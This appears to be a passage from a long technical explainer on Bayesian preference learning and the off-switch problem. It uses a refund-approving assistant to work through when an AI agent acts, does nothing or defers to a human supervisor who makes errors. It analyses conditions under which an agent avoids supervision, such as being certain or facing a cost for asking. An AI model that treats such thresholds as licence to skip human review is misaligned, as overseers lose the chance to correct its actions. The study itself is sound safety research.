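Benavoli and colleagues multiply these terms to get the likelihood of a set of comparisons. With σ = 1 and a true difference in utility of 1, the principal picks the better act 76% of the time. Their February preprint omits the √2, which raises this to 84%. As σ approaches 0, the probit likelihood approaches the likelihood for error-free comparisons.

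Multiplying the terms together assumes that every comparison has an independent error. This assumption fails if the employee misreads a claim once and then compares it with five others, because the same mistake affects all five answers. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated this by giving each temperature a single fixed error and generating 80 comparisons from the distorted utilities. A model that assumed independent errors fitted the distortions as if they were real preferences and was far too confident. They instead give each act its own error variable and infer it together with the utility. The two models agree if no act appears in more than one comparison.

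### What comparisons reveal about scale

Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the utilities, however many the agent asks for. This is why the average risotto curve still differed in shape from the cook's after 30 comparisons. The scale of the posterior comes entirely from the prior. After a single error-free choice of A over B, the expected difference between their utilities is 0.71 if v = 1 and 7.1 if v = 100. Since the data cannot determine v in this case, Benavoli and Azzimonti fix it at 1.

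The employee's errors add information about the size of the gaps in utility. If she chooses A over B in 92% of many repeated comparisons with independent errors, the gap between them must be about 2σ. The agent can therefore learn the ratio of v to σ from noisy comparisons, but not from error-free ones. This assumes the errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation for all acts. If she finds large refunds harder to judge than small ones, the agent will attribute her extra errors to smaller gaps in utility.

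The agent can also learn about utility gaps by letting the principal answer that she cannot tell which option is better. In a model that goes back to Luce (1956), she states a preference only if the utilities differ by more than a threshold δ. The agent can then infer that the gap is at most δ if she reports no noticeable difference, and more than δ if she states a preference. This measures utility in units of δ, so someone still has to specify what δ is worth in euros or minutes of her time.

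Ratings provide a scale directly. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) shows how to combine them with comparisons. The agent multiplies the two likelihoods and computes a single posterior, so a few ratings can set the scale for many comparisons.

### Approvals and denials

When the employee allows or stops a refund, she compares it with leaving the claim open. If U is the refund's advantage, she allows it with probability Φ(U/(√2σ)) and otherwise stops it.

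Ou's gateway, with its fixed threshold and noise of 1, uses the simpler form Φ(f(x)). The two forms agree if the threshold is the utility of the status quo and the agent measures f in units of √2σ. They differ when the status quo changes from one proposal to the next. For example, leaving a claim open may do harm when the customer is angry, even if it would be harmless with a patient one. If the employee approves the angry customer's refund, the comparison likelihood attributes part of her approval to the harm of waiting. A model with a fixed threshold attributes all of it to the refund and will overestimate how much she likes such refunds in general, unless the features of the act include the customer's mood.

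An approval gives the agent less information than a rating. Suppose the employee has rated A at 1, as before, and then approves B, with σ = 0.5. The estimate for B rises from 0.49 to 0.83, and its variance falls from 0.71 to 0.49. If she had instead rated B at 1, the estimate would have been almost the same, 0.87, but the variance would have fallen to 0.18.

Unlike with ratings, the new variance depends on the supervisor's answer. Suppose f has mean 2 and variance 1 for some act, so the gateway computes a 0.92 probability of approval. If the supervisor approves, the variance falls only to 0.87, because an answer that was already likely provides little information. If she refuses, the variance falls to 0.58 and the mean drops to 0.68.

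### Why the posterior is skewed

A rating of 1 makes values of f far above 1 and far below 1 equally unlikely, whereas an approval makes only strongly negative values very improbable. An approval barely distinguishes between f = 3 and f = 10, since the supervisor would almost certainly approve in both cases. The posterior after an approval therefore falls off steeply on the left and has a long tail on the right. Comparisons have the same effect on the difference between two utilities.

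The skewness of the posterior depends on the kernel variance, v, relative to the noise. After one approval with a prior mean of 0 and noise of 1, the skewness (0 for a symmetric distribution) is 0.14 if v = 1 and 0.85 if v = 25. A normal distribution is a good approximation when v = 1, but when v = 25 the result depends heavily on how the agent chooses it. The table gives the posterior for f under each method with v = 25, and the probability that the supervisor would approve the same act again.

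| Method | Mean | Variance | 95% interval | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.9 | 9.7 | −0.6 to 11.2 | 0.91 |
| Laplace | 1.9 | 5.5 | −2.7 to 6.4 | 0.77 |
| Expectation propagation | 3.9 | 9.7 | −2.2 to 10.0 | 0.88 |
| Variational | 3.9 | 6.5 | −1.1 to 8.9 | 0.92 |

### Laplace's approximation

Laplace's method fits a normal distribution to the peak of the posterior. To find the peak, the agent starts at the prior mean, approximates the sum of the log prior and log likelihood by a parabola at the current point, moves to the top of the parabola, and repeats until it stops moving. With a probit likelihood there is only one peak, so the search cannot get stuck at a lower one. The peak becomes the mean of the normal distribution, and the curvature there determines the covariance, with a sharper peak giving a smaller variance.

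If H is the matrix of curvatures that the answers contribute, the covariance is (K⁻¹ + H)⁻¹. Ratings with noise variances 1/H would give the same covariance, so Laplace's method in effect replaces each approval with an imaginary rating. In the table, this rating is 2.4 with a noise variance of 7. The agent can use the rating formulas to extend the result to new acts. Ou's gateway then computes the probability of approval as Φ(m/√(1 + s²)), where m and s² are the mean and variance of f. Ou considers that the whole calculation takes little computing time for the 100 to 1,000 decisions in a typical project.

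The Laplace approximation is centred on the posterior's peak, which lies far from the mean when the distribution is skewed. In the table, the Laplace mean is less than half the true mean, and the 95% interval misses much of the right tail. The approximation also puts the probability that f is negative at 0.21, when it is really 0.06. The agent therefore underestimates the probability that an approved act is acceptable. Ou found this kind of underconfidence in simulations of the gateway and attributes it to the Laplace approximation. With v = 1, the problem nearly disappears, and the probability of approval is 0.65 instead of 0.67.

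### Expectation propagation

Expectation propagation tries to match the mean and variance of the posterior instead of its peak. It also represents each answer by an imaginary rating, but it adjusts the ratings one at a time:

1. Start with imaginary ratings so noisy that they have no effect.
2. Choose one answer and remove its imaginary rating from the current approximation.
3. Multiply what remains by the true probit likelihood of that answer, and compute the mean and variance of the result. For a probit likelihood, there is a formula for both.
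4. Change the imaginary rating so that the normal approximation has this mean and variance.
5. Go through all the answers in this way until the ratings settle.

The mean and variance are exact for one answer, as the table shows, and usually close for many, although the method does not guarantee this. Even when they are right, the shape is wrong, because a normal distribution is symmetric and the true posterior is skewed. The interval in the table runs from −2.2, where the true posterior has almost no probability, to 10.0, although it should include values up to 11.2.

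Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008) compared the normal approximations for classification, which has the same kind of likelihood as approvals. According to Benavoli and colleagues, Nickisch and Rasmussen concluded that expectation propagation is always the most accurate, and that Laplace's method is preferable only when its somewhat shorter running time is essential.

### Variational approximation

A variational method looks for the normal distribution closest to the posterior. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities. The agent cannot compute this divergence directly, because it doesn't know the constant that makes the posterior integrate to 1. But the constant is the same for every candidate distribution, so the agent can instead maximise the average log-likelihood of the answers minus the candidate's divergence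 from the prior. It adjusts the candidate's mean and covariance in steps until further changes no longer increase this quantity.

The average is over the approximating distribution, so the penalty is large for a candidate that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, and small for one that leaves out part of the tail. The best candidate is therefore too narrow. In the table, it has the right mean but only two thirds of the variance. An agent that defers when it is uncertain would defer too rarely with this approximation. Builders still use the method widely because it works on very large datasets.

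### Sampling from the exact posterior

For probit comparisons and approvals, the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process. This is a generalisation of the Gaussian process in which the values at any finite set of points follow a skewed version of the normal distribution. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga proved that the posterior is also a skew Gaussian process for any mixture of ratings, comparisons and approvals with these likelihoods.

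The formula contains a probability over as many dimensions as there are answers, so in practice the agent draws samples. The procedure is easiest to follow if one thinks of a comparison as a rating of which the agent sees only the sign. When the employee chooses A over B, she perceives some positive difference between them, but she doesn't report its size. With a prior mean of zero, the steps are:

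1. Compute the prior covariance of the differences she perceives, WKWᵀ + 2σ²I.
2. Draw a set of differences from a normal distribution with this covariance, on the condition that all of them are positive.
3. Treat these differences as if she had reported them, and use the rating formulas to get a normal distribution for the utilities of the acts of interest.
4. Draw utilities from that distribution.
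5. Repeat thousands of times. The share of draws in which x beats o estimates the probability that x is better.

Each draw of differences gives a normal posterior. Mixing many of these posteriors produces the skew, because the differences have a truncated distribution.

The second step is hard because drawing at random and discarding any set with a negative entry would take far too long with 50 comparisons. Benavoli and Azzimonti use linear elliptical slice sampling, which never discards a draw. It starts from a point that satisfies all the conditions and draws a second point from the normal distribution, ignoring the conditions. It then traces an ellipse through the two points, computes exactly which parts of it satisfy the conditions, and picks a random point from those parts. That point is the next draw and the start of the next ellipse.

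Sampling also introduces error. With 10,000 independent draws, an estimated probability near 0.9 has a standard error of 0.003, but successive draws from this method are correlated, so the actual error is larger. Each new answer adds a dimension to the truncated distribution, but adding acts takes little computation because the agent can reuse its draws of the differences. Benavoli and Azzimonti choose the length-scale with a Laplace approximation to the marginal likelihood, so their sampled posteriors also depend on an approximation.

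### How large the errors are in practice

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga compared the methods on a wavy test function, with 45 comparisons between 25 points and a kernel variance of 50. All methods had the same prior, so any disagreement came from the approximation. The exact posterior of the difference in utility between each point and the best point was strongly skewed, and neither Laplace's method nor expectation propagation described it well.

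In a second experiment, the model received exact numerical values on the left half of a curve and 30 comparisons on the right half. The methods gave the same results on the left. On the right, Laplace's method put the mean much too low and missed much of the exact posterior's range, while expectation propagation used a large variance to cover the skewed tail. *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) reports a similar result for yes-or-no answers. Laplace's normal distribution had the right peak but placed too much probability on positive values, and expectation propagation usually covered the posterior better.

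Errors in utility differences matter most to an agent choosing whether to act or defer, because the advantage is the difference in utility between x and the status quo. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) compared Laplace's approximation with the exact posterior on the difference in utility from a reference point, again with identical settings for both methods, and found the approximation much worse. These experiments use simple one-dimensional functions, mostly with few comparisons, so the errors may be smaller in an application with plenty of data or a lower kernel variance.

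In both off-switch papers, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon acknowledge that the true posterior is skewed but replace it with a normal one to derive a formula for the value of deferring. An agent that samples from the true posterior can instead compute each option's payoff in every draw and average the results.

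## Deciding whether to act, do nothing or defer

After the employee rated A, the 10-euro refund, the assistant's estimate of A's advantage over leaving the claim open has a mean m of 0.80 and a variance s² of 0.20. For B, the 15-euro refund, the mean is 0.49 and the variance 0.71. Two customers now claim these amounts. For each claim, the assistant compares the expected payoffs of issuing the refund, leaving the claim open and asking the employee.

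### Without the option to ask, only the mean matters

Suppose the employee is on holiday and nobody else can answer. Issuing a refund then has an expected payoff of m and leaving the claim open has a payoff of 0, so an assistant that maximises the employee's expected utility issues the refund if m is positive, whatever the variance. For example, it issues two refunds that both have m = 0.5, even if one has s = 0.1 and the other has s = 10. The first is almost certainly better than leaving the claim open, while the second has a 48% chance of being worse. The assistant still issues the second because its larger possible losses are balanced by equally larger possible gains.

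The same is true of longer sequences of decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent in a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, behaves the same way if its designer replaces a distribution over reward functions with the average reward function. This holds only if the agent cannot learn more about the reward. The condition fails when an employee can stop a refund, because her decision gives the agent information about what the refund is worth to her.

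### The value of deferring

If the assistant defers, the payoff is U when the employee allows the refund and 0 when she stops it. Benavoli and colleagues compute the expected payoff in Lemma 1 of their December paper. Write μ for the posterior mean of a utility and K for the posterior covariance. Their expression is then

μ(x)Φ(m/τ) + μ(o)(1 − Φ(m/τ)) + [(K(x,x) − K(x,o)) + (K(o,o) − K(x,o))] φ(m/τ)/τ

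where τ = √(s² + 2σ²) is the total spread. To get the value over the status quo, subtract μ(o). The first two terms become mΦ(m/τ), and the covariances in the square brackets add up to s². This leaves

value of deferring = mΦ(m/τ) + (s²/τ)φ(m/τ)

A shorter derivation makes the two terms easier to understand. Let W be the advantage the employee perceives, which is U plus her errors about the two options. W has mean m and variance τ², and she allows the refund when W is positive. If the assistant knew W, its estimate of U would be m + (s²/τ²)(W − m), because only a share s²/τ² of the variance in W comes from U. The formula is the average of this estimate over all values of W, with 0 in its place when W is not positive. The first term is what deferring would be worth if she allowed the refund with probability Φ(m/τ) regardless of its value. The second is the value added because she allows good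 refunds more often than bad ones.

With choice noise of σ = 0.5, the two claims come out differently:

| | A (10 euros) | B (15 euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Total spread τ | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| Probability that she allows it | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| mΦ(m/τ) | 0.664 | 0.325 |
| (s²/τ)φ(m/τ) | 0.060 | 0.233 |
| Value of deferring | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Value of acting | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Best option | issue the refund | ask |

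The assistant estimates a 0.04 probability that A is worse than leaving the claim open, but a 0.17 probability that the employee would refuse A. Most of her refusals of A would therefore be mistakes. The assistant estimates a 0.28 probability that B is worse than leaving the claim open, so her refusals of B would more often be right, and they would prevent larger losses.

### A principal who never errs

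Without choice noise, the employee allows the refund exactly when U is positive, and the payoff from deferring is max(U, 0). This function is convex, which means that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0) = max(m, 0)

The right-hand side is the payoff of acting or doing nothing, whichever is better, so deferring is never worse than either. For the earlier refund worth either +4 or −6, the left-hand side is 2.8 and the right-hand side is 1. Benavoli and colleagues use this proof, which doesn't require a normal distribution.

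The first theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives the size of the gain. If Δ is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative, then

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }

When m is positive, the second expression is smaller, and the gain from deferring is the probability of a bad refund times its average harm. For A this is 0.037 × 0.18 ≈ 0.007, so deferring is worth 0.807, compared with 0.80 for acting. For B it is 0.28 × 0.52 ≈ 0.147, and deferring is worth 0.632. The gain is above zero whenever the agent considers both signs of U possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem of decision theory that free information, in this case the sign of U, never lowers the expected payoff of someone who uses it well.

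The gain from asking shrinks quickly as the agent becomes more confident. It is 0.40s at m = 0, 0.083s when m is one standard deviation from zero, 0.0085s at two and 0.0004s at three. A confident agent still prefers to ask, but so slightly that a tiny penalty for asking would change its choice.

When σ = 0, τ = s and the value of deferring is mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s). This is the expected improvement formula from Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the maximum or minimum of a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. The method fits a Gaussian process to the values seen so far and next tries the point with the largest expected improvement over the best of them. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) traces the formula to Jones and colleagues (1998), who assumed evaluations without noise. *On a New Improvement-Based Acquisition Function for Bayesian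 Optimization* (2018) derives it, for minimisation, by integrating over the region where there is an improvement. In the deferral problem, we integrate (m + sz)φ(z) over all z above −m/s, which gives the two terms mΦ(m/s) and sφ(m/s).

A builder who copies the formula from an optimisation library should check which variance it uses. *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations* (2023) describes the standard version, which measures improvement over the highest posterior mean among the points already tried and uses only the variance of the new point. The agent needs s², the variance of the difference between x and o. For the note that tells a customer his claim has arrived, the kernel variance was 100 but s² was only 0.2. At m = 0, the value of asking about the note is 0.18 under the correct formula but would be 4.0 under the library's.

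Expected improvement also counts only the benefit at the point tried, an assumption that *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) describes as its main limitation in unusual problems. The value of deferring has the same limitation, because the formula leaves out how asking about B would also improve the assistant's estimates for similar refunds.

### Choosing which act to propose

So far the act x has been fixed, but an assistant could also propose a partial refund or an exchange. In their December paper, Benavoli and colleagues compare rules for choosing x. Their "natural" rule picks the act with the highest E[max(ν(x), ν(o))], which is the expected improvement plus the constant μ(o). The "collaborative" rule replaces this quantity with the value of deferring to a principal who errs, so it favours acts whose merits she is likely to recognise. The "corporate" rule picks the act she is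 most likely to accept. They call it "corporate" because it leads to many messages in repeated use, and companies that charge per use earn more from frequent interaction.

The rules can lead to different proposals. Suppose σ = 0 and a voucher has m = 0.3 and s = 0.1. The employee would accept the voucher with probability 0.999 and B with probability 0.72, so the corporate rule proposes the voucher. The voucher's expected improvement is 0.30, compared with 0.632 for B, so the natural and collaborative rules propose B.

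The natural rule extends to several proposals at once. *qEUBO* (2023) selects the set of options whose best member has the highest expected utility, and proves that this set is the best question to ask when only one question remains and the answers contain no noise. With noisy answers, the set is no longer guaranteed to be the best question, but the paper shows that it is still a good one if the noise is logistic.

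### The threshold for a principal who errs

Benavoli and colleagues leave the decision for a noisy principal as a comparison of three payoffs. Rearranging their formula gives a threshold that they do not state. Let u = |m|/τ. If m is positive, deferring is at least as good as acting when

mΦ(u) + (s²/τ)φ(u) ≥ m

Moving mΦ(u) to the right-hand side and dividing by τφ(u) gives the rule: defer when

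s²/τ² ≥ u(1 − Φ(u))/φ(u)

If m is negative, the alternative is to do nothing, and the same steps lead to the same condition. The left-hand side is the share of the total variance that comes from the agent's uncertainty, with the rest coming from the principal's errors. The right-hand side depends only on how far the mean is from zero:

| u | Probability that she agrees with the agent's best guess | Smallest s²/τ² for deferring |
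|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.91 |

For A, the share is 0.20/0.70 = 0.29, below the threshold of 0.64, so the assistant acts. For B, the share is 0.59, above the threshold of 0.40, so it asks. With its mean unchanged, A's variance would have to be about 0.65, more than three times its actual value, for asking to be the better choice.

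When m = 0, the threshold is 0 and the agent defers however often the principal errs. Acting and doing nothing are then equally good on average, so her errors do no harm relative to the alternatives and her correct answers still help. As m moves far from 0, the threshold approaches 1 but never reaches it. A principal without choice noise has a share of exactly 1, which is always above the threshold, so deferring to her is always best.

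The probability of approval alone is not enough to decide whether to act, do nothing or defer. Ou's gateway asks when that probability lies between two fixed thresholds. But the probability is Φ(m/τ), which is the same whether τ consists mostly of the agent's uncertainty or mostly of the principal's errors. Suppose it is 0.75 for two refunds. The agent should then defer only if its own uncertainty makes up at least 53% of the variance, τ². If that share is 80% for the first refund, the agent should ask, because the employee knows something it doesn't. If the share is 30% for the second, the agent should issue the refund, because it already has a good estimate and the employee would often answer wrongly. An upper threshold of 0.9 agrees with the formula when the share is 73%. With a smaller share, the gateway asks too often by the standard of expected payoff.

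### The general result from 2017

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already found a more general condition, which covers other kinds of error. Let π(U) be the probability that the principal allows an act worth U. If the agent's belief is normal with mean m and variance s², their second theorem states that

Δ = s² · E[π′(U)] − |m| · P(correction)

Here π′ is the slope of π, so E[π′(U)] measures how much more likely she is to allow the act when it is slightly better. A correction occurs when she overrides the agent's best guess, by stopping an act with a positive mean or allowing one with a negative mean. The proof uses an identity for normal variables, E[U·π(U)] = E[U]·E[π(U)] + s²·E[π′(U)].

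The first term is the gain from corrections that follow the principal's preferences. The second is the loss the agent would expect if corrections were unrelated to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of lightning that switches the robot off. If the principal errs in the way that Benavoli and colleagues assume, the average slope is φ(u)/τ and the probability of a correction is 1 − Φ(u), which gives the threshold again. For A, the gain is 0.060 and the loss is 0.136, and for B, the gain is 0.233 and the loss is 0.160.

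Deferring can only be worthwhile if the average slope is positive. If the principal were, on average, more likely to stop good refunds than bad ones, the agent would have no reason to ask.

In their calculations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the logistic curve π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). The principal is almost always right when β is close to 0 and decides almost at random when β is very large. The average slope of this curve is E[π(1 − π)]/β. The numerator is largest when her answer is hard to predict, and dividing by β lowers the slope when she errs often. In their plots for this curve, the incentive to defer is strongest when s is high and β is low.

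A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool illustrates the opposite case. The car can be quite sure that it should drive there safely, so m is positive and s is small. β is large because the toddler may press a big red button for any reason or none, and she would be unlikely to understand a problem with the car even if there were one. The car should therefore not offer her the button.

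When the agent is certain of the principal's utility, s² = 0 and only the loss term remains, so deferring is optimal only if the principal never makes a correction. According to a corollary for this case, that happens exactly when she is rational. Even then the agent gains nothing by asking, because she would only confirm what it was going to do.

### How choice noise affects the decision

If the posterior stays the same, more choice noise always makes deferring less valuable. The derivative of the value with respect to τ is

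−(φ(m/τ)/τ²) · [s² + m²(1 − s²/τ²)]

which is negative whenever s is above zero. The table shows the value of deferring for the two refunds. Their posteriors do not change with σ, because they come from a rating, which has its own noise level.

| σ | Deferring on A (acting: 0.80) | Deferring on B (acting: 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
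| 2 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Coin toss | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The assistant should stop asking about A once σ exceeds about 0.16, and about B once σ exceeds about 0.86. An error in the estimate of σ can therefore change the decision. If the employee is careful in the morning, with σ = 0.5, and hurried in the afternoon, with σ = 1, the assistant should ask about B in the morning and issue the refund in the afternoon.

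When the agent has learned from comparisons or approvals, choice noise also makes old answers less informative. The posterior mean therefore stays closer to zero and the variance stays higher, and both changes favour asking. Suppose the employee has never rated a refund but has approved A once, and the prior for each refund has mean 0 and variance 1. The next claim is for B. The table compares different assumptions about her errors, using a normal approximation to the posterior.

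| Assumed choice noise | m for B | s² for B | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 throughout | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| σ = 0 for the old approval, σ = 1 for the next answer | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| σ = 1 throughout | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

An assistant that makes the second assumption issues the refund, because it allows for error in the answer she would give now but not in the one she gave before. If it applies the same noise level to both answers, it asks. The gain from asking is then 0.09, compared with 0.16 for an employee who never errs, so in this example the extra uncertainty makes up for only part of the loss from her errors.

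### The four cases of the 2025 proposition

Benavoli and colleagues combine these results in a proposition with four cases, depending on whether the principal errs and whether the agent is uncertain. The agent has no uncertainty when its prior variance has shrunk to zero.

| | Agent has no uncertainty | Agent is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Principal never errs | Deferring equals the better of acting and doing nothing | Deferring is always optimal |
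| Principal errs | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its value is at least that of both alternatives |

All four follow from the formula for the value of deferring. With s = 0 and σ above zero, for example, the formula reduces to mΦ(m/(√2σ)). This is less than m if m is positive and less than 0 if m is negative. (If m is exactly 0, the options tie, an exception that the proposition omits.)

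In Benavoli and colleagues' game, both players know the prior, so an agent without uncertainty is also right about the principal's utility. They add that their conclusions would hold even if the agent were wrong, which is more worrying. Suppose an assistant is certain that a refund is worth 0.5 when it is worth −3. It issues the refund without asking, although an employee with σ = 0.5 would almost certainly have stopped it.

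They conclude that, when the principal errs, an agent accepts her supervision only if it is uncertain about her utility. But uncertainty is not enough to make it defer. The assistant is uncertain about refund A and still issues it without asking.

Under this conclusion, every choice not to defer counts as avoiding supervision. An assistant that issues a refund on its own does avoid supervision, but one that leaves a claim open because m is −2 does not, since the employee can still decide the claim later. In a footnote to their February paper, Benavoli and colleagues justify treating every choice not to defer this way by assuming that the agent proposes only acts that improve on the status quo whenever it can. Under that assumption, the alternative to deferring is to act.

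Uncertainty is still necessary for deferring to a principal who errs when her errors are not random. In a second version, the principal follows Luce's threshold model and may answer that she cannot tell which option is better if the difference in their utilities is within a threshold. The payoff of deferring is then a pair of values, one for each option, minus a small penalty for her indecision. An agent that knows her utilities loses by deferring if the difference is within the threshold and breaks even otherwise. For an agent that is uncertain, Benavoli and colleagues give a strict and a lenient test. The strict test lets it defer only if the lower of the two values is at least as good as both acting and doing nothing, while the lenient test requires this only of the higher value.

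### A simulation with four posteriors

The proposition assumes a normal posterior, but the posterior after comparisons is skewed. Benavoli and colleagues therefore ran a simulation to see how the method of approximation affects the agent's decisions. They drew 1,000 utility functions from Gaussian processes with a mean of zero, a squared-exponential kernel, and random length-scales and variances. From each function they generated 30 noisy comparisons with σ = 1. The agent then computed its posterior by one of four methods and chose whether to act, do nothing or defer:

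- a point estimate, the peak of the posterior with no measure of uncertainty
- Laplace's approximation
- expectation propagation
- sampling from the exact skewed posterior

The agent with the point estimate never deferred. The other three agents made similar decisions, and the one that sampled from the exact posterior came closest to optimal. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that approximate Bayesian inference is better than ignoring uncertainty.

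The point-estimate result was inevitable, because an agent with s = 0 that knows the principal errs values deferring less than its best alternative. For B, such an agent would value deferring at 0.37 and acting at 0.49. It would issue the refund and lose about 0.07 compared with asking. The simulation is more informative about the other three agents, since no theorem guaranteed that their decisions would be similar. But Benavoli and colleagues report how often each agent chose each option, not how much utility the principal lost through wrong choices. Their simulated principals also had utilities drawn from a Gaussian process, as the model assumes, so the result may not hold for people whose preferences fit the model less well.

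The normal approximation can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the prior for an act has mean 0 and variance 1, the employee approves it once with σ = 0.5, and the same act comes up again. The posterior mean is 0.651, and the formula gives deferring a value of 0.661, so the assistant asks. But the exact value of deferring is 0.651, the same as acting. If she refused this time, her two answers would cancel out and the estimate would return to 0, where acting and doing nothing are equally good, so no answer could improve the decision. The normal approximation overvalues asking because it puts too much probability on strongly negative values of U.

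An agent can avoid this error by averaging payoffs over samples from the exact posterior. For each sampled advantage U, the expected payoff of deferring is U·Φ(U/(√2σ)).

### What the result implies for neural networks

In February, Benavoli and colleagues wrote that the agent should not estimate utility with a model that provides no measure of uncertainty, "such as a neural network". The December paper narrows this to models that give only deterministic point predictions, and a footnote explains that "deterministic" has this meaning throughout the paper.

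The narrower version is correct, but it rules out a kind of output, not a kind of model. The proposition uses only the posterior's mean and covariance, whether they come from a Gaussian process or a network. The simulation adds no separate evidence about networks, because "NN" in the results chart stands for the agent with the point estimate. Benavoli and colleagues treat that agent as equivalent to a neural network with regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme estimates).

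Neural networks can also provide uncertainty estimates. Benavoli and colleagues' references for Laplace's approximation include MacKay's *Bayesian methods for backpropagation networks* (1996), which is about neural networks. A simpler approach is to train several networks on the same answers from different starting points. Suppose five of them estimate a refund's advantage at 1.3, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4. Their mean is 0.5 and their variance 0.445. With σ = 0.5, deferring is worth 0.508, slightly more than the 0.5 from acting, so the assistant asks. If it used only the average of the five estimates, it would issue the refund.

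The disagreement between the networks is only a rough substitute for a posterior variance. All five might make the same mistake about an unfamiliar refund, which would make s² small when it should be large. A single network that predicts the probability of approval combines the agent's uncertainty and the employee's errors in one number, but the agent needs to know each separately to decide whether to ask.

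## Accounting for the cost of asking and for repeated questions

Each question takes some of the employee's time, which the assistant has so far ignored. Let c be the cost to her of one question, in the same units as her utility. The assistant should then ask only if the value of deferring exceeds the value of the better alternative by more than c.

| | Gain from asking if she never errs | Gain from asking if σ = 0.5 |
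|---|---|---|
| A (10 euros) | 0.007 | −0.075 |
| B (15 euros) | 0.147 | 0.073 |

If the employee never errs, a cost of 0.01 is enough for the assistant to issue refund A without asking, but it still asks about B up to a cost of 0.147. With σ = 0.5, the assistant issues A without asking even at zero cost, and it stops asking about B at a cost of 0.073.

If asking has no cost, the agent asks about every act with m = 0, however often the principal errs. With a cost c, it asks about such an act only if 0.4s²/τ exceeds c. For the note telling a customer that his claim has arrived, s² is 0.2. With σ = 0.5, the gain from asking is then at most 0.095, so the assistant never asks about the note if the cost is 0.1.

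To set c, the builder can ask the employee how many interruptions she would accept to prevent one mistake that lowers her utility by 1 unit. If she says ten, c is 0.1.

### A certain agent never pays to ask

Benavoli and colleagues add a cost c to their game for every answer the principal sends. The cost of earlier answers is the same whatever the agent does next, so the only cost that affects its decision is that of the extra answer deferring requires. They show in a corollary that an agent without uncertainty (s = 0) never defers under such a cost, even to a principal who never errs. Deferring is then worth at most max(m, 0) − c, which is less than the better of acting and doing nothing for any positive c.

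They conclude that a principal who values her supervisory role should not penalise messages to the agent. But this protects her role only weakly, because an agent that is already certain is at best indifferent to asking, even without a penalty. Having no penalty also has a drawback for an employee who never errs, because an uncertain assistant would interrupt her about A for an expected gain of 0.007.

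The corollary depends on how the builder measures the cost of asking. Benavoli and colleagues note in their February paper that a utility learned only from comparisons has no absolute scale, so a fixed cost such as 0.1 has no clear meaning. They therefore set the cost to γ|ν(o)|, where ν(o) is the utility of the status quo and γ is above zero. If the builder multiplies all utilities by 10, the cost and the gains from asking both grow tenfold, so the decision stays the same.

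If the builder adds a constant instead, the agent's decision to ask can change. With γ = 0.1 and a status quo utility of 0.5, a question costs 0.05. Adding 10 to every utility leaves all preferences, m and s² unchanged, but raises the cost of a question to 1.05. An assistant that would have asked an error-free employee about B no longer does. If the scale puts the status quo at 0, asking has no cost for an agent with no uncertainty. Deferring to a principal who never errs then ties with the better alternative, and the corollary fails.

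When the agent is uncertain how much the principal values the status quo, the expected cost of asking is γ times the average of |ν(o)|. With a mean of zero this is 0.8γ√K(o,o), so the cost rises with that uncertainty. In the note's example, K(o,o) was 100. With γ = 0.1, a question would cost 0.8, more than four times the maximum value of an error-free answer, even though nearly all of the uncertainty cancels out of the decision itself.

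A builder can avoid both problems by setting the cost of asking as a fraction of a difference in utility, for example a tenth of the difference between granting and refusing a typical 10-euro refund. Adding a constant to all utilities leaves that difference unchanged, and rescaling them rescales the cost in proportion.

### How deference fades with evidence

Suppose the employee rates the same refund several times, with v = 1, a rating-noise variance of 0.25 and σ = 0.5. Each rating reduces s², and the range of means at which the assistant asks shrinks with it:

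| Ratings | s² | Asks if \|m\| is below | Largest possible gain from asking | Asks if \|m\| is below, with c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.326 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.057 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.026 | never |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.013 | never |

If the utilities of different refunds follow the prior, the assistant asks about all of them before it has any ratings, roughly 21% after one rating each, and roughly 2% after ten each.

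After ten ratings, the assistant can still be quite unsure whether a refund is an improvement. At m = 0.03, it assigns a probability of 0.42 to the refund being worse than leaving the claim open, yet it would not ask the employee. It would learn little from her answer, because her errors in comparing the two options have a standard deviation of 0.71, while its remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of only 0.16.

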